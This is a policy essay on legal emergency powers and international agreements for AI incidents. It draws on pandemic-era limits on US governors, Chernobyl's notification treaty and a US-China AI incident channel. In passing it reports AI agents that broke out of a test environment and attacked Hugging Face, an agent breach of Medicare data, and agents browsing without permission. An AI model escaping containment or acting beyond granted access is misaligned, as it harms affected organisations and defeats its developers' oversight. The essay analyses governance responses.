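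A legislature could apply the same idea to AI models that break out of a test environment, by requiring the developer to stop the tests until officials have looked at the containment. It would then face a difficult choice about whether the pause should end automatically if officials never look. OpenAI's staff had noticed one such escape by 26 May 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face. A pause that ended automatically after ten days would have let OpenAI resume the tests on 5 June even if nobody in government had read the report, and the attack might still have happened. A pause that lasted until an official approved the repairs would probably have prevented the attack, but such a rule would also let an understaffed or hostile agency halt a company's research by not answering its letters.

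## Pandemic emergency powers and the case for limits

An emergency measure that continues until an official ends it can last a very long time, as several American states found during COVID-19. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) reports that all fifty governors used existing emergency powers in the spring of 2020. These powers were easy to activate. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency on 10 March, a day before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and ordered residents to stay at home 13 days later. Later disputes were largely about who could end an emergency.

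### Michigan's two emergency laws

Whitmer relied on two statutes. Under the Emergency Management Act of 1976, she had to end an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature agreed to extend it. The Emergency Powers of the Governor Act of 1945 had no such limit. It let the governor issue any "reasonable" orders she considered "necessary" to protect life and property or bring the emergency under control, until she declared the emergency over.

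On 1 April she asked the legislature to extend the emergency by 70 days, but it agreed to extend it only to 30 April. On 30 April she ended the emergency under the 1976 act, immediately declared a new one under the same act, and announced that the emergency under the 1945 act continued. Three medical practices and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued.

On 2 October 2020, in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*, all seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the new declaration under the 1976 act. Justice Stephen Markman, writing for four of them, explained that otherwise a governor could escape the legislature's limit by declaring the same emergency again. The court also struck down the 1945 act, by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the broader and longer-lasting a delegated power is, the more precise the legislature's instructions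 must be, and that "reasonable" and "necessary" gave the governor no real guidance. The dissenters thought the wording was as precise as the subject allowed, which is a fair point about a law for emergencies that nobody can foresee.

Whitmer had used the powers for 206 days by then, the last 155 of them without the legislature's consent. According to ICLE (2020), a legal education institute in Michigan, she asked the court to delay the effect of its ruling until 30 October, and the court refused. But the state continued to impose restrictions. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) says that within days the state health department issued its own orders on masks and gatherings under a different statute, and that a month later it closed high schools and colleges. The center's legal arm helped bring the case, so it is not a neutral source. The center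 counts 30 Michigan laws that grant emergency powers. In 2022, legislators sent Whitmer eight bills to limit such laws, and she vetoed them all.

### Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Ohio

Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, proclaimed a disaster emergency on 6 March 2020 and could renew it himself. The statute appeared to let the legislature end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, and in June the legislature passed one. But the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Wolf v. Scarnati* (2020) that the resolution had to go to the governor, who could veto it. The legislature therefore needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over the governor's objection.

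The legislature's Republican leaders responded with a state constitutional amendment, which a governor cannot veto. Voters approved it in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania Constitution*, an emergency declaration now lasts 21 days unless both houses extend it, so a majority in either house can let it expire by not voting for an extension. The governor also needs both houses' approval to declare a new emergency on "substantially similar" facts. The Pennsylvania Senate took up a resolution to end Wolf's emergency on 10 June 2021.

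| State | Power before | How long governors used it | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | No time limit under the 1945 act | 206 days, until the ruling | 1945 act void; 28-day limit of the 1976 act remains |
| Pennsylvania | Governor could renew alone | 461 days, until the Senate took up the resolution | 21 days unless both houses extend |
| Kentucky | No legislative approval needed | About 17 months, until the new limits took effect | 30 days unless the legislature extends; it can end an emergency at any time; the attorney general must approve the suspension of statutes |
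| Ohio | No legislative approval needed | About 15 months, until the governor ended the emergency | 90 days unless the legislature extends; a standing committee can rescind orders, by Schwab's account |

### The case against short limits

Schwab counts sixteen states, with about 43% of the US population, where governors lost emergency powers. As a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, he is defending an office he worked for, but he concedes that some governors imposed needless restrictions or kept emergencies going too long. He accepts "principled constraints", which make a governor answer for decisions, but rejects "structural disablements", which stop the response. He would accept a limit of 60 to 90 days with an easy extension, but not one of 10 to 30 days. Ohio's 90-day limit would meet his standard, but its committee would not, because it lets a few legislators cancel an order without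 passing a law.

His practical point is strong. Forty states have part-time legislatures, and before the pandemic only the governor could call a special session in 14 states. A wildfire can easily burn for more than 21 days while the legislators who must vote on an extension are away at their other jobs. The vote is also crude, because legislators who dislike one order may have to end the whole declaration, and federal disaster aid depends in practice on keeping it. Even before the new limits, Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, had criticised state laws for giving legislatures only an "on/off switch". The new limits mostly changed the default, so that a declaration now ends unless the legislature votes to extend it.

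Kentucky soon had to use its new procedure. In September 2021 Governor Andy Beshear called the legislature into a special session, and within three days it extended the emergency to mid-January and ended the statewide mask requirement in schools. Beshear opposed ending the mask requirement, but the legislature avoided the paralysis that Schwab fears. This was an easy test, though, because the emergency was already 18 months old and legislators knew the issues well. They would know much less about an AI agent discovered ten days earlier.

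Schwab thinks the limits were largely political revenge by Republican legislatures, some of them gerrymandered, against Democratic governors. Party clearly mattered, since the Michigan court split four to three along party lines. But Ohio's legislature overrode a governor of its own party, and New York's Democratic legislature took powers back from a Democratic governor. Schwab also objects that Pennsylvania held its vote at a low-turnout primary. But the ballot wording hardly favoured the change, since it included a warning that a declaration would expire "regardless of the severity of the emergency", according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Emergency Declarations Amendment (2021)*.

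Some of Schwab's alternatives would suit AI orders well. Under one, a long emergency would automatically bring the legislature back into session, unless its leaders agreed with the governor and waived the session. Under another, legislators could rescind one order without ending the emergency declaration. Weiss similarly suggests a fast-track approval vote, modelled on the procedure Congress uses to review agency rules. Schwab also proposes a referendum after six months, but that would be far too late for a dispute over a single AI model.

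### Turning disaster laws on AI

Most state disaster laws are still broad, and in October 2026 the Cato Institute warned that governors could use them against AI. Legislators wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster may be able to suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property, presumably including data centres.

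Pennsylvania's constitution already has a suitable category for an AI emergency. The section reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Disaster emergency declaration and management* lists "technological disaster" among the types a governor may declare, and allows a declaration when the threat is imminent.

Cato wants states to change these laws before anyone is tempted to use them:

- **Trigger.** A governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's unexamined internal warning would not be enough.
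- **Legislative approval.** A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration.** Declarations would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **Scope.** The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Cato says a governor could still act in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true under everything on its list except the trigger, which requires independent findings. Those take time, and the developer usually has the first evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's staff noticed that their models had reached the open internet 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but under a rule that disregards internal warnings, officials would have had to wait for someone else to find out. A better rule would allow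 a short order based on an internal warning and require an independent finding to renew it.

The 14-day vote has the same problem as Pennsylvania's 21 days if the legislature is not sitting. The *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020), a model law from the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, deals with this by letting legislatures ratify orders in special sessions. It also adds expedited court review, so that a company or citizen can challenge an order without relying on legislators.

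Cato does not mention any governor who has used a disaster law against an AI company. Governors seem content to leave the largest risks to the federal government. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November their national association asked for federal oversight of risks of national scope. But public fear could change that quickly. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely.

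### Speech, pressure and favouritism

A government with power over AI models can also control what people read and write with them. The Cato Institute argues that a president could use such a power against a company whose model seems "too woke" or biased, and call the order a safety measure. It points out that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their products a deceptive practice. According to Londono, wide discretion helps the government stop an incident quickly but also helps it censor, while strong protection for speech slows the response. He would therefore make officials prove their case to a judge, with a faster procedure for imminent risks.

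Officials can apply a neutral-sounding rule according to their politics, as they did during the pandemic. Governors closed "non-essential" businesses and services. According to Schwab, Republican-led states often classed abortion as non-essential, while Democratic-led states classed it as essential. Restrictions on worship led voters in Texas and Louisiana to add protections for it to their constitutions, with 62% and 79% of the vote. Fourteen states also barred their governors from changing firearms rules in an emergency, although no governor had tried to. Officials could likewise apply a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" to one AI company and not to its rival.

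Officials may not need to use an emergency power to influence a developer. They can resort to "jawboning", which means pressing a private company to do voluntarily what the government could not easily order. Having an emergency power makes this pressure more effective. Expiry dates and court review, the usual safeguards, do little to limit it, because a threat does not expire and there is no formal order for a court to review. Legislators could require officials to record and later publish any request they make to a developer about a model's release. This would make private pressure riskier for officials, though it would not prevent it.

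Adam Thierer told Reason that a federal shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He may be right, but nobody has used such a power yet, so his claim rests on how governments have used other powers.

### Whether advance safeguards hold

The best reply to these objections is that officials will act in a crisis whatever the law is, and that a law with a trigger, an expiry date and a right of appeal restrains them better than improvised powers do. The unexplained export-control order against Claude Fable 5 is the obvious example of improvisation. Cato partly agrees, since it also wants the rules settled early. It complains that states limited their governors' powers only after governors had used them, which made the reforms reactive and partisan.

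The pandemic record supports the reply, but not firmly. Michigan had written the 28-day limit in advance as a safeguard, but it restrained nobody for five months because an older law without a limit was still in force. When the court struck down that law, officials used a third. The Mackinac Center observes that President Trump later did something similar. After the US Supreme Court ruled that an emergency economic powers law did not authorise his tariffs, he turned to other tariff laws. A new AI statute would restrain officials only if it also stopped them from using older laws to get the same result.

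Pennsylvania's safeguard failed for a different reason. The legislature had the right to end an emergency, but the first time it tried to do so against the governor's wishes, its decision turned out to need his signature, whereas an expiry date takes effect without anyone's signature.

Schwab cites about 1,000 lawsuits as evidence that governors' power was always subject to checks. Courts mostly upheld the restrictions, and only the Michigan ruling permanently removed a power. Even that ruling came too late to help a business that had been closed since March. An AI order might last only weeks, so a right of appeal would help little unless a judge had to rule within days.

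In the Michigan case, all seven justices agreed on the 28-day limit, where the law was specific, but divided by party over the words "reasonable" and "necessary". This is a reason to draft emergency laws carefully. Precise limits seem to leave judges less room for politics, and they may do the same for officials who have to decide whether an order is lawful before they sign it.

### When to act on an uncertain warning

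Safeguards determine what happens after an order. Officials still have to decide whether a doubtful warning justifies one, and some simple arithmetic helps. Let p be the probability that the warning is right, B the harm that acting now would avoid, and C the cost of an order that turns out to be mistaken. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C. It therefore pays when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

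Suppose B is $1 billion, the amount of property damage that several American AI laws and drafts treat as catastrophic, and C is $100 million. The threshold for acting is then 100/1,100, or about 9%. Officials should therefore act on a warning that is probably wrong if it has more than a 9% chance of being right.

B is only the harm avoided by acting now instead of after further checks. If a model is securely contained and will not be released for a month, waiting a week to test it adds almost no risk, so B is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, however terrible the possible disaster. During an attack on a hospital network, nearly all of the harm may depend on what is done in the next few hours, so B may be almost as large as the total harm.

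A short order lowers C. Suppose that a mistaken suspension costs $5 million a day:

| Length of order | Cost if mistaken | Threshold if B is $1 billion | Threshold if B is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $15 million | 1.5% | 13% |
| 20 days | $100 million | 9% | 50% |
| 90 days | $450 million | 31% | 82% |

With B at $1 billion, a warning with a 5% chance of being right would justify a three-day order but not a 20-day one. This assumes that officials use the three days to investigate and extend the order if the danger is real, since otherwise they would only postpone the harm. A 17-day extension would cost up to $85 million, so it would be justified only if the chance that the warning was right had risen above about 8%. If the investigation lowered that chance to 1%, the order should lapse. This is the economic case for a sunset, and for Cato's demand that each renewal rest on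 new evidence.

The order also has to be reversible. If $40 million of the cost came on the first day, because customers left and never returned, a mistaken three-day order would cost $55 million. The threshold would then rise to 5.2%, and the 5% warning would no longer be enough. Officials can keep this cost down by restricting only one function, or by letting customers move to an older version of the model.

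Acting at low probabilities means being wrong most of the time. If each warning had just over a 9% chance of being right, about ten out of eleven orders would be mistaken, even if officials followed the rule correctly. People would stop taking the orders seriously, and C should include that loss. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* makes this argument about rhetoric. It responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who called AI a "national emergency" in a speech on 2 December and said he would "rather [be] safe than sorry". The speech had no legal effect, but Cato fears a "boy who cried wolf" problem when a real emergency comes. It cites the alarm in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that now seems basic.

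All three numbers are hard to estimate. There are too few past warnings about frontier AI to show how often they come true, and the people best placed to estimate p often have an interest in the answer. A developer may play down a flaw in its own model, and a competitor may exaggerate it. B is even easier to inflate. An official who claims that $1 trillion is at stake lowers the threshold to 0.01%, which almost any rumour would meet, and one who claims that human extinction is at stake can justify almost any action under the rule. A company can also inflate C. If B is $1 billion and the company persuades officials that a suspension would cost $10 billion, the threshold rises to 91%.

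Officials also don't bear the losses their mistakes cause. Schwab notes that courts generally refused compensation to businesses that governors had closed, even when the losses were severe. Compensating a company for a mistaken order would make the government pay C from its own budget, but it might make a cautious agency even slower.

Legislators could take some of these judgments away from the person who signs the order. Londono wants a clear threshold for harm, like the 50 casualties or $1 billion in Anthropic's draft, and wants the government to carry the burden of proof. Such a threshold sets how bad the feared event must be, but not how likely. If a judge required the danger to be more likely than not, that standard would balance the harms correctly only when a mistaken order would do as much harm as the order might prevent. It is far too strict for a three-day order and may be too lenient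 for an indefinite one. A law could instead require reasonable suspicion at first and stronger evidence at each renewal, with someone other than the original signatory judging the evidence.

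## Agreements between states prepared before a crisis

Even a well-drafted emergency order binds only the people and companies that a government can reach. Britain would need American help to shut down a model running in Virginia, and the United States would need Chinese help with one in Beijing. Governments could promise each other this help in advance, but treaties usually take years, and few states want to limit their own AI industry.

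*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that rapid agreement may become possible only after a disaster. The US government has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Medium-sized countries worry about losing access to the best models. A crisis could break this deadlock by making inaction worse than cooperation, but only for a short time, so the paper recommends that governments have draft agreements and institutions ready. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis and call their plan second-best.

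### What governments could prepare

Under the plan, states would draft treaties now, settling the scope, main obligations and technical terms, and leaving formal approval and the hardest enforcement questions for later. Each treaty would be modular, so negotiators could pick the parts that fit the crisis. The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments wanted it.

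States would also agree on red lines, or AI risks they all consider unacceptable. Crossing a red line, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would trigger a procedure such as reporting the threat. AI safety institutes, including Britain's AISI, would get a formal role in crises and could host cross-border rapid-response teams.

Developers would handle the technical part by building in kill switches and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs. These measures don't need a treaty, and neither do the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and could extend those arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

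Wilkinson and colleagues draw their lessons mainly from three crises. When the financial crisis of 2007–08 hit, central banks and the G20 already existed, so they could agree on new rules afterward. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain reformed its handling of cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 did far more damage but still produced little lasting cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that agreement is most likely when the facts are clear, the harm hits all major powers equally, people trust the experts, and institutions already exist.

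These conditions fit the three cases partly because the team derived them from those cases. Kigali also fits the main argument poorly, since governments agreed on it without a sudden disaster. The Chernobyl nuclear accident is a fairer test of the conditions because the paper mentions it only in passing.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until almost three days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments then negotiated two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and another on emergency assistance, and adopted both five months after the explosion.

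| Date | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 1986 | The reactor explodes | 0 |
| 21 May | The IAEA's board decides to have treaties drafted | 25 |
| Mid-August | Experts from 62 countries finish both drafts | About 111 |
| 26 September | The IAEA's member states adopt them | 153 |
| 27 October | The notification treaty takes effect | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | The assistance treaty takes effect | 306 |

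The experts drafted both treaties in only five weeks, and they could draw on many earlier agreements and guidelines. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces this preparation back to 1959, when the IAEA had a plan for arranging help to member states after an accident with radioactive materials. Four Nordic countries signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963. The agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and from 1977 several European countries signed bilateral agreements on notification and mutual help. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985. Its record of the 1986 negotiations contains these guidelines and working drafts of both treaties.

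By the time of the accident, officials had spent years working out what a country should report, but 19 years of model agreements had not produced a worldwide obligation to report it. Another IAEA treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft, shows how slowly such work goes without a disaster. A conference recognised the possible need for it in 1975, governments adopted it in 1979, and it took effect only in February 1987.

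The comparison supports Chatham House's view, though some of the difference comes from how the treaties were drafted. The notification treaty could take effect 30 days after three states agreed to be bound by it, while the theft treaty needed 21 states. The drafters of an AI treaty for emergencies could also require only three.

#### What it requires and what it leaves out

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and endanger people in another state. Article 2 requires the country responsible to tell the affected states and the IAEA "forthwith" what happened, when and where, and then to "promptly" supply information that helps them limit the harm.

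The duty to report an accident "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and the country that had the accident judges for itself whether the release could matter abroad. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but Article 3 lets states report them voluntarily, and the five nuclear powers declared that they would.

The treaty also does nothing to make reactors safer, and governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994. In March 1987 an IAEA committee still regarded a treaty on states' liability for damage abroad as a longer-term possibility. After the crisis, governments agreed quickly to tell their neighbours about accidents, which was the cheapest measure, but took much longer to agree on anything that would require them to spend money or give up control.

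Chernobyl also casts doubt on equal harm as one of the four conditions. The fallout harmed the Soviet Union and parts of Europe far more than the United States or China, yet all of them signed. Equal harm may matter less when a duty is so easy to meet, or when every government with reactors can imagine having the next accident.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington to set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. This arrangement was much looser than a treaty. The announcement came 66 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

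*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November". Arab 48 noted that the American text did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides were discussing uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

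Officials were supposed to work out the details around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

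Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included that agreement.

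The leaders' conversation arguably met the promise to hold an exchange by November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. Accounts of the meeting focus on military decisions rather than how the channel would work. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

| | Nuclear treaty of 1986 | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Accidents whose radiation could endanger another state | "Incidents", with no public definition |
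| Who must be told | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government, through an office not yet named |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | Not public |
| What to say | Nature, time and place, then whatever helps limit the harm | Not public |
| Is it binding? | Yes | No treaty |

So far the channel binds no developer and has not visibly changed what any developer does, so it is not a response in the sense used for the other cases. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington could convince Beijing that a rogue American AI agent in a Chinese power network was not a deliberate attack. A phone call from a known official would help, especially if it came before China found the agent.

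That official would first have to know about the agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country needs a domestic system that requires large developers to report serious incidents. The United States has no such system at the federal level. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline between capitals would not have shortened that delay.

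Experts also disagree about how serious an incident should be to trigger contact. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger, which would cover a case like the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would want an incident involving nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. These views are compatible if technical staff handle the smaller incidents and leaders hear only about the most serious ones.

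### Did anyone cross the line?

The Swedish plant could measure Chernobyl's fallout without Soviet help, and the Soviet government could not plausibly blame another country. AI incidents are harder to trace and interpret. In October, investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division conceded "unintended web-browsing behavior" but found no deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. If a treaty prohibited agents from acting without permission, both sides could cite this case in support of their position.

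Wilkinson and colleagues suggest joint investigations and see the safety institutes as trusted technical authorities. But they think cross-border response teams are most feasible among allies, such as the members of the Five Eyes intelligence network. China would be very unlikely to accept that group's finding against a Chinese company. They also want domestic emergency powers to activate automatically when a trigger is met, which would make every dispute over a finding more consequential.

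A weaker duty might work better between rivals. Each government could promise to answer within, say, 24 hours when the other asks whether an agent belongs to one of its companies. They would not first have to agree that anyone had crossed a line. The Tencent report suggests that outsiders can sometimes detect enough to ask the question. Chatham House recommends that third parties watch for unusual AI behaviour from outside, much as financial regulators monitor markets before they inspect a firm.

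### Secrecy and opposition to global rules

A government that reports an incident also reveals something about what its models can do and where its networks are weak. Companies have reasons to keep quiet too. Chan told the news agency AFP that Chinese developers are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Under China's domestic reporting rules, officials can still keep what they learn to themselves. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

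The negotiators of 1986 avoided a similar problem by leaving weapons out. An AI agreement could ask for the time, target and effects of an incident but not model weights or complete logs. It would probably also have to exclude secret military systems, even though an accident involving one could be the most dangerous kind.

The United States has also ruled out the more ambitious parts of the plan for now. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. In Shenzhen Trump said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it". That position rules out an international body that could order a model offline, but still allows a duty to notify, since the 1986 treaty gave the IAEA no control over reactors.

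Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. Chatham House would answer that a crisis could change this, but the most likely kind of crisis may make cooperation harder. If an American company's AI agents disabled Chinese hospitals, China would have someone to blame, and the Chatham House paper lists blame among the reasons cooperation failed during the pandemic.

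### Preparing for the wrong crisis

Negotiators tend to write agreements for the kind of disaster they have in mind. In September 1987, a year after governments adopted the notification treaty, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died. The contamination stayed inside Brazil, so the treaty, which was designed for fallout that drifts across borders, would not have required the government to tell anyone. Similarly, an agreement to keep humans in charge of military decisions would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a company's test.

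Modules reduce this risk only if someone has already written one that fits the crisis. They also leave negotiators with more to argue about when time is short.

The nuclear experts were dealing with reactors that had changed little since the guidelines of 1985, but AI is changing quickly. A red line based on what models could do in 2026 may be out of date by the time of a crisis, like the size thresholds in the American bills. A duty to report what happened, when and where should stay useful for much longer.

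States could therefore put the duty to notify in the treaty itself and the technical thresholds in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works partly this way. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without each country having to ratify the change.
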